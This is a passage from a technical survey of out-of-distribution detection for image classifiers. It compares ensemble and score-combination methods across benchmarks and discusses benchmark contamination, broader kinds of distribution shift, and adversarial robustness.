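| Fourth-lowest p-value | below 0.225 | 0.55, accept | 0.18, flag |
| Mean p-value | below 0.32 | 0.50, accept | 0.19, flag |

No single network would flag input B at the 5% level, but only about one ID input in 700 would produce seven independent p-values with a mean this low. Correlation weakens that evidence. If the p-values had a correlation of 0.5, the detector would flag an input only if their mean fell below about 0.15, so it would accept input B. A rule based on the lowest p-value would still flag input A, because correlation raises that rule's threshold.

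On ImageNet, Textures images probably resemble input A, since nearly every one got a low p-value from at least one of the six networks. SUN and Places images seem closer to input B. Many of them get only mildly low p-values from any network, so adding up the evidence across networks helps detect them.

### Comparisons at matched TPR

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have rerun BH, voting and the mean on one model zoo with every rule recalibrated. The closest direct comparison of BH with a pooling rule dates from 2024. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* combined p-values from the layers of one network at a TPR of about 95%. With a ResNet-18 and the KNN score, these were the average FPRs in percent:

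| ID data | Last layer only | BH | BY | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.09 | 10.72 | 10.64 | 7.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.84 | 45.61 | 45.48 | 34.76 |

BH and BY differ by only about 0.1 points, as they should if the TPRs are well matched, so a difference in TPR is very unlikely to explain Fisher's lead of 3 to 11 points. One likely reason for the lead is that an unusual image disturbs many layers at once, which makes the signal dense.

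Bhuyan argues for the minimum p-value on the opposite grounds, that CLIP, DINOv2 and the ResNet-50 respond to different kinds of OOD input, so one of them usually gives the strongest evidence that an input is OOD. Removing one network at a time produced results that support this. Without CLIP, the ensemble's FPR95 on SVHN rose from 30.1% to 49.4%, and without DINOv2, its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 25.7% to 51.2%.

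Bhuyan also proves that, at any common threshold, the minimum detects at least as many OOD inputs as the best single network. This guarantee has the same problem as the FPRs above. A threshold of 0.05 on the minimum of three independent p-values would reject 14% of ID inputs. Keeping the TPR at 95% requires lowering the threshold to 0.017, and the guarantee then compares the ensemble with single networks that also use 0.017, rather than with single networks at 95% TPR. In the experiments, CLIP alone had an FPR95 of 13.9% on SVHN, while the ensemble had 30.9%.

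The study tests the minimum against one rough equivalent of averaging, a single diffusion model trained on the features of all three networks together. By Bhuyan's argument, such a model in effect adds the three log-likelihoods. Its FPR95 was higher than the ensemble's on SVHN (38.8% against 30.9%) and CIFAR-100 (38.8% against 25.5%), but lower on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (12.7% against 19.5%). This is weak evidence against averaging p-values, because raw log-likelihoods are not on a common scale. The ResNet-50 has by far the most features and may dominate the sum, which would explain why the joint model did best on the corrupted images, which the ResNet-50 is especially good at detecting.

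*TriScore* compares an equal-weight average of three scores from one network with a gate that gives more weight to whichever score is furthest outside its normal range. The average performed best overall on ordinary OOD images. The gate did better on most networks when the inputs were ID images altered to fool the classifier, where the three scores were more complementary.

Performance also depends on whether one averages before or after scoring. *COOkeD* (2025) tested both in an ensemble of three classifiers, and averaging the classifiers' separate MSP scores consistently gave the lowest AUROC.

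### When BH is still the better choice

BH is clearly better than the mean when joint calibration is impossible. Suppose several hospitals each calibrate one network on their own private images and share only p-values for new inputs. Nobody can then measure how the p-values vary together on ID images. BH still keeps its TPR if the networks are independent or positively dependent in the required sense. The mean needs a threshold of 0.025 to keep its TPR under any dependence, and even at 0.05 it missed 27.92% of OOD images on CIFAR-10.

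This situation is uncommon, though. An engineer who has downloaded a model zoo can run all its networks on the same ID images. Xue and colleagues did this to check their TPR.

BH's list of responsible models can also help an engineer investigate a false alarm or find a network that has stopped working properly. Every BH flag comes with at least one network that has a low p-value, whereas a flag from the mean may have no such network, as with input B. But an engineer can store all the p-values alongside the mean, so the need for a record is not a strong reason to accept a worse ranking.

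The choice between rankings is harder, because nobody knows before deployment whether OOD inputs will produce sparse or dense signals. How the networks differ gives some indication. Networks that differ only in their seeds will probably respond to the same images, which favors averaging. If the networks are specialists like Bhuyan's three, the minimum or BH is the more natural choice.

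## Can several scores or mixed model types replace a zoo?

On ImageNet, combining several scores on one network performs almost as well as ZODE with six networks. A single vision transformer reached an average FPR95 of 26.14% on the four usual OOD sets, compared with 24.14% for the zoo. But all the scores depend on the same features, so if an OOD image has the same features as an ID image, no combination of scores can tell them apart. A few models of different kinds can avoid this problem with less compute than a large zoo.

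### Twenty-eight scores from one network

Dadalto and colleagues gained 1.4 points of AUROC by pooling 14 scores from one ResNet-50. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) later tested 28 scores in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-200.

The 28 scores consist of twelve basic scores and sixteen variants, which compute a logit score after ReAct, ASH or SCALE has changed the features. ASH sets small activations to zero, and SCALE multiplies the activations by a factor that depends on the image. Many of the 28 scores carry the same information. After SCALE, for example, the energy score and the maximum logit had almost identical AUROCs on every test, such as 93.02% and 93.01% on far-OOD data for ImageNet-200. This is probably because SCALE enlarges the logits, so the largest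 one dominates the energy score.

The table shows which scores complemented each other, according to one of the search methods. GEN is a generalized entropy, and RMDS is a refined Mahalanobis score. ViM combines the energy score with the part of the features outside the main directions of the ID data. AUROCs are in percent.

| ID data and OOD type | Best single score | AUROC | Chosen set | AUROC |
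|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | KNN | 90.7 | KNN, energy | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, far | GRAM | 93.3 | KNN, GRAM, ViM | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-100, near | GEN | 80.4 | Entropy, GEN, RMDS, ViM | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-100, far | GRAM | 86.6 | KNN, GRAM, RMDS, ODIN with ReAct | 90.7 |
| ImageNet-200, near | Entropy | 83.8 | KNN, entropy, maximum logit with ASH, ODIN with ASH | 85.1 |
| ImageNet-200, far | Energy with SCALE | 93.0 | Energy with ASH, GEN with ReAct, maximum logit with SCALE, ViM | 95.8 |

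Every chosen set uses both features and logits. As in Dadalto and colleagues' test, a weak score could still be useful in a set. ODIN with ASH had the lowest near-OOD AUROC of all 28 scores on ImageNet-200 (58.89%), but the search selected it.

Novello and colleagues compared four ways of combining the scores:

- **Majority vote.** The detector flags an image if at least half of the scores would flag it.
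- **Empirical distribution.** The detector computes the share of calibration images that look no stranger than the test image on any of the scores. It flags the test image if this share is high.
- **Copulas.** The detector estimates the same share with a formula, which has one part for each score's distribution and another (the copula) for the dependence between scores.
- **Center-outward quantiles.** An optimal-transport algorithm matches the calibration images' scores to points on nested spheres, so that unusual combinations end up on the outer spheres. A new image gets the average quantile of its five nearest calibration images.

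With the empirical distribution, an image ranks as highly suspicious only if it is strange on every score. An image that is stranger than 99.9% of calibration images on one score but only 50% on another is stranger on both scores than at most 50% of them. An image that is stranger than 90% on each score is stranger on both than at least 80%, so it ranks as more suspicious. Like the mean p-value, this rule suits dense signals.

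For sets of three or more scores, the best version of the copula method assumed that the scores were independent and uniformly distributed. A uniform distribution fitted by maximum likelihood runs from the lowest to the highest observed score, so this version amounts to rescaling each score to between 0 and 1 and multiplying the results.

With the search method used in the table, the four rules were never more than 1.6 points apart, so the choice of scores deserves more attention than the choice of rule.

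### How the search uses OOD data

Novello and colleagues tried all 378 possible pairs of the 28 scores. For larger sets, they used beam search and sensitivity analysis to avoid testing every combination. Beam search, which produced the sets in the table, starts with the three best single scores, tries adding each of the others, keeps the three best sets and repeats this until the sets have four scores. Sensitivity analysis tests 1,000 random sets and uses logistic regression to find the scores that appear most often in good ones. It did better than beam search on near-OOD data for ImageNet-200, reaching 88.2% with copulas, probably because beam search can miss good combinations of weak scores. Using more than four scores brought almost no further gain.

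All three searches rank the sets by AUROC on half of the images from each OOD test set, and the published results come from the other half. The searches therefore still tailor the chosen set to the kind of OOD data in the test. The best single score is also chosen with hindsight, so the comparison is fairly even, but neither result shows what an engineer could achieve without OOD data.

To come closer to that situation, Novello and colleagues drew up shortlists with other OOD images, which for ImageNet-200 came from the remaining 800 ImageNet classes. They still used images from the OOD test sets to pick the final set from each shortlist. Even with this help, seven of the twelve combinations of rule and search did worse than the best single score on far-OOD data for ImageNet-200. A method in *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) selects scores without OOD data by choosing ones that are only weakly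 correlated on ID images.

The gains were smallest on near-OOD data for the two CIFAR datasets, where the best result from any rule and search beat the best single score by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points on CIFAR-100. No pair selected by the search beat KNN alone on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, although Novello and colleagues write that every search strategy found an improvement on every benchmark.

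One forward pass is enough for most of the sets. Those with ODIN need more computation because ODIN runs the network a second time.

### The Multi-Method Ensemble

A fixed combination makes the search unnecessary. Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combined several scores with feature truncation, the general name for methods such as ReAct and SCALE. The Multi-Method Ensemble (MME) works as follows:

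1. The network computes the image's features in one forward pass.
2. SCALE produces one modified copy of the features. VRA produces another by suppressing small activations, amplifying medium ones and clipping large ones.
3. MME computes the energy score after SCALE. After VRA, it computes ViM and two further scores, one based on the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries and one on principal components.
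4. It computes a score from the distance to the nearest class mean, using the unmodified features.
5. It multiplies the scores, after converting them to positive numbers where necessary. It doubles the result if the nearest class mean belongs to the class that the network predicts.

The last step works because the two predictions agree more often on ID images. With a vision transformer, they agreed on 90% of ImageNet images but only 43% to 66% of OOD images, depending on the OOD set.

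Rakotoarivony also offers a theoretical argument for multiplying scores. Let $V(S)$ be the mean of score $S$ on ID images minus its mean on OOD images. The argument assumes that two scores have at least as high a covariance on ID images as on OOD images. Since the mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, it follows that

$$V(S_1 S_2) \ge V(S_1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[S_2].$$

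If $S_2$ has an OOD mean below 1, the proof multiplies $S_2$ by a constant to raise its mean to at least 1. The product of the two scores then has a gap at least as large as that of $S_1$ and, by symmetry, that of $S_2$.

But a larger gap between means doesn't imply better detection. Multiplying any score by ten makes its gap ten times as large without changing any decision. A product can even do worse than one of its factors while meeting all the assumptions. Suppose $S_1$ is 2 for every ID image and 1 for every OOD image, and $S_2$ is 1 or 3 with equal probability for any image. The covariance is zero in both groups, and the gap grows from 1 for $S_1$ to 2 for the product. But the product is 2 or 6 for ID images and 1 or 3 for OOD images, so AUROC falls from 100% to 75%.

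The argument also includes Rakotoarivony's hypothesis that truncation widens the gap for any score. Rakotoarivony supports it with tests of eight scores, in which all but the Mahalanobis score benefited.

The case for MME therefore depends on its results. The table compares MME's average FPR95 (in percent) with that of its strongest component in the published comparison. BiT is a large convolutional network. The ViM figures are for unmodified features.

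| ID data and network | Strongest component | FPR95 | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | ViM | 16.48 | 15.60 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | ViM | 38.36 | 28.96 |
| ImageNet-1K, BiT | Energy with SCALE | 35.94 | 27.57 |
| ImageNet-1K, vision transformer | Energy with SCALE | 27.67 | 26.14 |

The gain was large in two cases and small in the other two. ASH was the best competing method with BiT, at 33.19%, but it failed on the vision transformer, at 93.76%. MME had the best average on both networks, so it is at least a safer choice. The BiT comparison probably contains a copying error, since it lists identical results for VRA and ReAct on all four OOD sets.

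Rakotoarivony reports near-OOD and far-OOD results for BiT on ImageNet-1K only in a plot, without exact figures. MME had the highest AUROC on both kinds of data.

Adding another score to MME did not help. On the vision transformer, two candidates left the average FPR95 almost unchanged, and GEN raised it from 26.14% to 29.77%. Both this test and the study of MME's two settings used the OOD test sets. Rakotoarivony acknowledges that this protocol may not be ideal for real applications, but AUROC varied by less than two points across reasonable settings.

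### One network against six

MME and ZODE used the same four sources of OOD images for ImageNet, which allows a rough comparison (FPR95 in percent):

| Detector | Forward passes | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, energy | 1 | 6.04 | 37.09 | 45.27 | 28.12 | 29.13 |
| Vision transformer, MME | 1 | 2.16 | 35.92 | 46.71 | 19.77 | 26.14 |
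| DINOv2, KNN | 1 | 3.84 | 29.84 | 38.47 | 35.74 | 26.97 |
| ZODE, six networks | 6 | 2.27 | 41.74 | 49.37 | 3.17 | 24.14 |

MME did better than the zoo on three of the four sets, and the zoo's lead again comes entirely from Textures. Most of MME's performance comes from the vision transformer, which reached 29.13% with the plain energy score. MME's other scores lowered this by only three points.

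On CIFAR-10, MME does not make up for a weaker network. MME with a DenseNet has an average FPR95 of 15.60%, while KNN alone with a contrastively trained ResNet-18 has 11.03%, although the two averages cover somewhat different OOD sets.

### A few models of different kinds

*COOkeD* combines three classifiers that differ in how they learned the classes. It needs only two forward passes because two of the classifiers share CLIP's image encoder.

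1. An ordinary network trained on the ID data, such as a ResNet-18, computes class probabilities.
2. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into a feature vector. Its text encoder has already done the same for a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each ID class. Zero-shot CLIP takes the cosine similarity between the image and each phrase, multiplies it by 100 and applies the softmax. "Zero-shot" means that this step needs no training on the ID data.
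3. A linear probe, a single layer trained on CLIP's features of the ID images, computes a third set of probabilities.
4. The detector averages the three probabilities of each class.
5. It computes the entropy of the averaged probabilities and flags the image if the entropy is high.

This entropy is the classifiers' average entropy plus their mutual information, which measures how much they disagree, so disagreement only supplements the classifiers' own uncertainty. Disagreement alone is a poor OOD score for networks with different seeds.

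COOkeD uses no OOD data for tuning and gives all three classifiers equal weight. The probe has to be trained on labeled ID images, so the full version is not strictly post hoc, but a version without the probe is.

The table compares COOkeD with its components on near-OOD data, using a ResNet-18 and a medium-sized CLIP model. It shows AUROC in percent, with MSP instead of entropy as the score.

| ID data | ResNet-18 | Probe | Zero-shot CLIP | COOkeD |
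|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.16 | 79.90 | 73.99 | 84.32 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy training labels | 71.56 | 74.55 | 73.99 | 78.00 |
| ImageNet-1K | 77.66 | 76.92 | 75.06 | 82.22 |
| ImageNet-1K, altered ID images | 63.91 | 60.40 | 66.17 | 68.12 |
| Satellite images | 94.91 | 96.32 | 72.50 | 94.30 |
| Textures | 71.53 | 80.74 | 59.63 | 77.70 |

About 40% of the labels in the noisy version of CIFAR-100 are wrong. The altered version of ImageNet adds corrupted images, drawings and other unusual pictures of the ID classes to the test. For satellite images and textures, the OOD images come from held-out classes of the same dataset.

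COOkeD beat its strongest component in the first four rows, by 1.2 to 4.6 points. It lost by 2.0 points on satellite images and 3.0 on textures, because zero-shot CLIP is weak there and still has a third of the weight. On far-OOD data, its margin ranged from −0.3 to 3.9 points. Part of the benefit is protection against picking the wrong component, since each of the three was the strongest in at least one row. But an AUROC of 68.12% on the altered ImageNet images is too low for most uses.

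Mixing model types also took less compute than training several conventional networks. *COOkeD* reports results for an ensemble of a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, all trained on the ID data. On ImageNet-1K, the ensemble's AUROC averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD data was 84.00%, compared with 84.08% for COOkeD with a ResNet-18. The ensemble needs three forward passes and has about ten times as many parameters to train as COOkeD.

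The other components matter less when the CLIP model is stronger. On ImageNet-1K, the ensemble's average AUROC was 84.08% with the medium-sized CLIP, against 80.72% for the probe alone. With a larger CLIP, the gap shrank to 87.80% against 87.23%. The ensemble kept a large advantage when the training labels were noisy (88.13% against 79.46%), so it can still be worth using with a strong model if the labels are unreliable.

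A single network with a good score can also match COOkeD. On ImageNet-1K, SCALE with one ResNet-50 averages 88.94% AUROC, slightly above the 88.48% of COOkeD with a ResNet-50 and the larger CLIP.

### When shared features limit the gain

A network trained to separate a few classes may never learn the features that distinguish those classes from others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then tested it on dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.7%. Logit scores cannot recover the missing information, because the network computes the logits from the same features.

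To estimate this limit for larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, an advantage no real detector has. The classifier still could not clearly separate the harder OOD sets from ImageNet for any of four networks. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for feature-based methods. That claim is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear score might separate images that a linear classifier cannot.

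Part of the error comes from the score. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best revealed a given OOD set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others. Combining several scores can recover some of the information that a single score leaves unused, and it doesn't require knowing the OOD data in advance.

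Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, did this by splitting the features in two. One part points along the classifier's weight vector for the predicted class. The residual is everything perpendicular to it, which has no effect on that class's logit. CORE measures how well the direction of an image's residual matches the average direction for the predicted class, standardizes this score and the energy score, and adds them. It needs one forward pass and no OOD data. These are average AUROCs over eight OOD sets, in percent, with the correlation between the two scores on ID images:

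| ID data and network | Energy | Residual | CORE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 0.06 |

CORE beat the better of its two scores by 1.8 to 3.6 points. The gain was largest on the wide ResNet, where the two scores were most correlated, although Yang and colleagues attribute CORE's success to low correlation between the scores. The scores were about equally strong on that model, which also helps when combining them.

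Low correlation between two scores does not help if one of them carries no information. ComboOOD adds a Mahalanobis score to a KNN score. On a ResNet-18, their correlation was −0.06, but the Mahalanobis score was at chance level and contributed only noise.

The limit of combining scores is clearer on near-OOD data. On SSB-hard, CORE did worse than the energy score alone with the ResNet-50 (67.6% against 70.3%) and with ViT-B (70.1% against 71.5%). It did better only with Swin-B (83.1% against 79.1%).

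Earlier layers partly address this problem, since they may contain information that the last layer has discarded. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) computes the mean feature vector of each class at the last three stages of a network. At each stage, it takes the cosine similarity between the test image's features and the closest class mean, and it averages the three values. This takes one forward pass, and weighting the stages equally requires no OOD data. The paper plots an improvement over the last layer alone on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but gives no exact figures.

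The improvement over MSP was almost entirely on far-OOD data (FPR95 in percent). CIFAR-100 is the near-OOD set when CIFAR-10 is ID, and vice versa.

| ID data and network | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, three stages | SVHN, MSP | SVHN, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 46.29 | 50.27 | 19.17 | 5.92 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 47.06 | 45.81 | 17.71 | 6.53 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.26 | 79.84 | 83.01 | 22.31 |
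| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 62.15 | 79.15 | 52.74 | 17.91 |

House numbers differ from CIFAR images in simple visual patterns, which earlier layers capture well. But telling an unfamiliar animal from a familiar one requires features the network may not have learned at any layer.

An engineer who has some OOD images of the expected kind can repeat the test with the linear classifier. If the classifier can separate them from ID images using one network's features, a better score or combination of scores may be enough. If it can't, a model trained on different data is more likely to help than another score on the same features.

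## Do the gains hold on harder and broader benchmarks?

ZODE's lead over DINOv2 on ImageNet came from Textures, and about a quarter of the Textures images show something from an ImageNet-1K class. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counted how many of 400 random images from each of the common ImageNet test sets contain an ID object. Some sets include entire ID classes under another name, such as "hayfield" in Places, which matches ImageNet's "hay". In other images the ID object appears by accident, like the zebra in a photograph labeled "striped".

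The table gives the percentage of such images, and the last two columns are calculated from it. A perfect detector would accept 95% of these images, as it would any other ID images, and the benchmark would count each accepted image as an error.

| Test set | Images with ID objects | FPR95 of a perfect detector | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.5 | 2.4 | 98.8 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 4.7 | 97.6 |
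| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 19.2 | 89.9 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 24.3 | 87.2 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 39.5 | 79.2 |
| Places | 59.5 | 56.5 | 70.3 |

SUN, the fourth of the usual ImageNet sets, was not among those they checked, but it consists of scenes like Places.

Contamination can make a better network look worse. In one example, a vision transformer recognized the oranges behind a flying fox and gave a confident prediction, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but its low confidence counted as a correct detection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Places, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 19.6 points with MSP and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis score, so the gap between the two scores also grew.

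### What is left of the zoo's lead

ZODE with six networks accepted only 3.17% of the Textures images, far fewer than a perfect detector would, so it must have flagged at least 87% of those that contain ID objects. These images are unusual for ImageNet, since a zebra's stripes may fill the whole frame, but flagging them is a mistake if OOD means that an image contains none of the ImageNet classes.

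The published figures give a range for the results on Textures without its contaminated images. DINOv2 accepted 35.74% of all the images as in-distribution. Its FPR95 on the clean images would be 13.6% if it accepted every contaminated image and 48.0% if it accepted none. ZODE's would be at most 4.3%, so it would still beat DINOv2 by between 9 and 48 points.

DINOv2 did better than the zoo on Places, but contamination there is so common that DINOv2's 38.47% FPR95 is compatible with any FPR95 from 0% to 95% on the clean images. Only iNaturalist is nearly clean. The zoo's FPR95 on it is 2.27%, as low as a perfect detector's, and DINOv2's is slightly higher at 3.84%.

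SSB-hard, half of OpenOOD's near-OOD group for ImageNet, has the same problem. Its AUROC ceiling is about 79%, which partly explains low scores on it. A detector that scores above the ceiling, like CORE with Swin-B at 83.1%, also ranks many images with ID objects as unusual.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, the other half, to avoid such contamination. They inspected every image and left out any that might show an ID object. Pooling 14 scores from one ResNet-50 still raised AUROC on NINCO by up to two points over the best single score, so that gain doesn't depend on contamination. ImageNet-OOD, a larger hand-checked set, has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Rerunning ZODE on these two sets would be more informative than another result on Places.

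### Classes that the networks have already seen

"OOD" can mean "unlike the training data" or "outside the classifier's classes". For a network trained only on ImageNet-1K, the two meanings mostly agree. They differ in a model zoo, because each member has its own training data. A donut belongs to no ImageNet-1K class, but donuts almost certainly appear in the training data of a network trained on a billion web images.

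Pre-training some members on the OOD test classes does not affect the TPR, because each p-value compares an input with ID calibration images, regardless of what else the network was trained on. But a low FPR on those classes may then overstate how well the zoo would detect something new to all its members, such as a product released after they were trained.

Bitterwolf and colleagues provide some evidence on this, but for ImageNet-21K, a labeled collection with many more classes than ImageNet-1K, rather than for web data. They divided NINCO's 64 classes into those that overlap with ImageNet-21K and those that do not. The table shows how much pre-training on ImageNet-21K lowered the mean FPR95 of four architectures, in points.

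| Network | MSP, no overlap | MSP, overlap | Mahalanobis, no overlap | Mahalanobis, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 13.5 | 18.3 | 24.9 | 33.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 6.1 | 20.9 | 18.8 | −1.8 |
| DeiT3-B | −2.5 | 6.8 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 12.7 | 18.3 | 28.3 | 14.2 |

Pre-training helped more on classes the networks had already seen when the score was MSP, but with the Mahalanobis score it usually helped more on classes they hadn't seen. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that overlap with the pre-training data makes no substantial difference, though they warn that the two groups differ in size (9 and 55 classes) and difficulty. At least with the Mahalanobis score, most of the benefit can't come from having seen the test classes.

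A detector can still miss a class that its model saw in pre-training. A vision transformer trained to classify all of ImageNet-21K labeled 92% of the Galápagos fur seals correctly. The best detector in the study, which used a transformer pre-trained on the same data, accepted 98% of them as in-distribution, often mistaking them for sea lions. It also accepted 84% of the donuts, which it confused with bagels. Zero-shot CLIP, trained on web images, had a mean FPR95 of 68.9% on the overlapping classes, even with the better of two scores.

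### Five kinds of shift

New classes are only one way for an input to be unusual. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) introduced BROAD, a benchmark of twelve datasets with ImageNet-1K as ID:

- **New classes:** iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O.
- **Adversarial attacks:** ImageNet images with small changes, computed by two methods (PGD and AutoAttack), that make a classifier fail.
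- **Synthetic images:** pictures of ImageNet classes from BigGAN and Stable Diffusion, 25 per class from each.
- **Corruptions:** blur, noise, snow and excessive brightness, all at the highest of five levels.
- **Multiple classes:** 2,000 photographs in which at least two ImageNet classes take up much of the picture.

Each photograph in the last group contains a second object from another class, so any single label is partly wrong. The detectors could barely distinguish a control set of similar single-class photographs from in-distribution data, so they were responding to the second object and not to the source of the photographs.

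Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested 17 single scores on a vision transformer (ViT) and a ResNet-50. The table gives the AUROC in percent for some of these scores and for the researchers' ensemble, a Gaussian mixture of eight scores from the same network. SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for its predicted class.

| Network and score | New classes | Attacks | Synthetic | Corruptions | Multiple classes | Average |
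|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, MSP | 90.56 | 58.45 | 64.78 | 78.62 | 71.93 | 72.87 |
| ViT, energy | 95.52 | 59.72 | 65.91 | 83.83 | 71.27 | 75.25 |
| ViT, Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.38 | 74.75 | 68.98 | 83.29 | 63.41 | 77.56 |
| ViT, Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.17 | 85.64 | 72.45 | 95.55 | 26.06 | 73.77 |
| ViT, mixture | 94.97 | 82.67 | 78.45 | 92.76 | 73.27 | 84.42 |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis, last layer | 72.32 | 68.91 | 55.41 | 75.24 | 38.92 | 62.16 |
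| ResNet-50, SHE | 76.71 | 68.37 | 63.87 | 89.79 | 60.91 | 71.93 |
| ResNet-50, mixture | 80.42 | 75.21 | 62.38 | 90.56 | 60.79 | 73.87 |

Every individual score did poorly on at least one kind of shift. The Mahalanobis score over all layers was the best of the 17 on the ViT for detecting attacks and corruptions, but it ranked images containing several classes as more normal than ordinary ImageNet images.

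### The Gaussian mixture

The mixture treats an image's eight scores as a point $s$ in eight dimensions and estimates how common such points are among ID images:

$$p(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

Guille-Escuret and colleagues fitted the ten weights, means and covariance matrices to held-out ID images that the network classified correctly. An image with a low density $p(s)$ counts as OOD.

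This differs from averaging in two ways. First, the density also falls when a score is unusually high, so a score that ranks some OOD images as more normal than ID images can still help. Second, the mixture can detect unusual combinations. Suppose two standardized scores are jointly normal and have a correlation of 0.9 on ID images, and a test image scores 1.5 on one and −1.5 on the other. Neither value is remarkable, and their average is exactly 0. But two scores that normally rise and fall together almost never differ this much. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the pair is

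$$\frac{1.5^2 + 2(0.9)(1.5)(1.5) + 1.5^2}{1-0.9^2} = 45,$$

and fewer than one in five billion ID images would lie that far out.

On the ViT, the mixture's average AUROC was 6.9 points higher than the best single score's. On the ResNet-50, Guille-Escuret and colleagues report a gain of 4.04 points, but SHE scored 71.93% in their results, which reduces the gain to 1.94 points.

The mixture seldom beat the best single score for a particular kind of shift. Choosing the best score for each kind in advance would give an average of 85.8% on the ViT and 75.5% on the ResNet-50, one to two points above the mixture, but the mixture works without knowing which score is best. For new classes, the usual OOD task, the mixture did worse than the best single score on both networks (94.97% against 97.38%, and 80.42% against 81.55%).

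The full mixture takes 11.5 times as long as a forward pass on the ViT, because some scores need extra passes or gradients. A version with five fast scores adds only 25% to the time of a forward pass and still averages 82.65%. On the ResNet-50, however, the fast version beats SHE by only 0.3 points.

BROAD's ensemble combines scores from a single network, so it is only indirect evidence about model zoos. Some of its results for individual networks suggest that adding a second network would help. On ImageNet-O, which was built to fool a ResNet, MSP had an AUROC of 28.55% with BROAD's ResNet-50 and 82.31% with the ViT.

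A good score can fail on even trivial inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested detectors on synthetic images such as plain black, white and gray squares, which a broken camera might produce. On a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis score and ViM accepted all of them, while MSP and a cosine score accepted none. A detector that combines these four scores by their lowest p-value could catch a black image that two of them miss.

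### Corrupted images that the classifier gets right

At the highest brightness level, the ResNet-50 still classified 55.64% of the images correctly, and the ViT 76.12%. In BROAD's main evaluation, a detector scores better for flagging all of these images, even though they are still in-distribution (ID) by the usual definition, which makes every flag a false alarm.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues therefore ran a second evaluation, in which the detector separates corrupted images the classifier gets wrong from clean images it gets right. On the brightness images, the energy score's AUROC on the ResNet-50 rose from 75.78% to 90.93%. Many of its apparent misses in the first evaluation were probably images the classifier still classified correctly.

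The ViT mixture averaged 90.13% in this error-detection test across clean images, attacks and corruptions, compared with 86.07% for the best single score. On the ResNet-50, the mixture virtually tied with the best single score (85.65% against 85.58%). Plain MSP detected mistakes on clean images better than the mixture on both networks, with 89.16% against 82.61% on the ViT.

Whether a flag is a success depends on what happens next. If a flagged image goes to a person for review, flagging one that the classifier had right wastes the reviewer's time, and accepting one that it had wrong lets an error through. The metric that Li, Sha and colleagues proposed in 2026 follows this reasoning. It uses one threshold for the OOD score and another for the classifier's confidence, and it counts an acceptance as correct only if the input is ID and the predicted class is right. With $A$ for the number of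 correct acceptances,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{A}{\text{all accepted inputs}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{A}{\text{all ID inputs}},$$

and the final figure is the best harmonic mean of the two over all pairs of thresholds.

Scoring OOD detection jointly with the detection of ID mistakes can reverse a ranking. Li, Sha and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without CutMix. The CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD, but its confidence was less useful for identifying its own mistakes, and the ordinary network scored better on the joint metric. A zoo could have the same weakness without it showing in AUROC or FPR95, which don't measure how well ID mistakes are caught.

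### Attackers who know about the detector

BROAD's attacks are designed to fool the classifier, not the detector, but they can still badly distort a score computed on the attacked network because they push that network toward a confident wrong answer. When PGD targeted the ResNet-50, the energy score on that network had an AUROC of 18.52%, far worse than chance, while the score on the ViT had 63.68% for the same images. When PGD targeted the ViT, the AUROC was 25.20% on the ViT and 59.42% on the ResNet-50. Using the network that wasn't attacked therefore avoids most of the harm, but it detects the attack only slightly better than chance.

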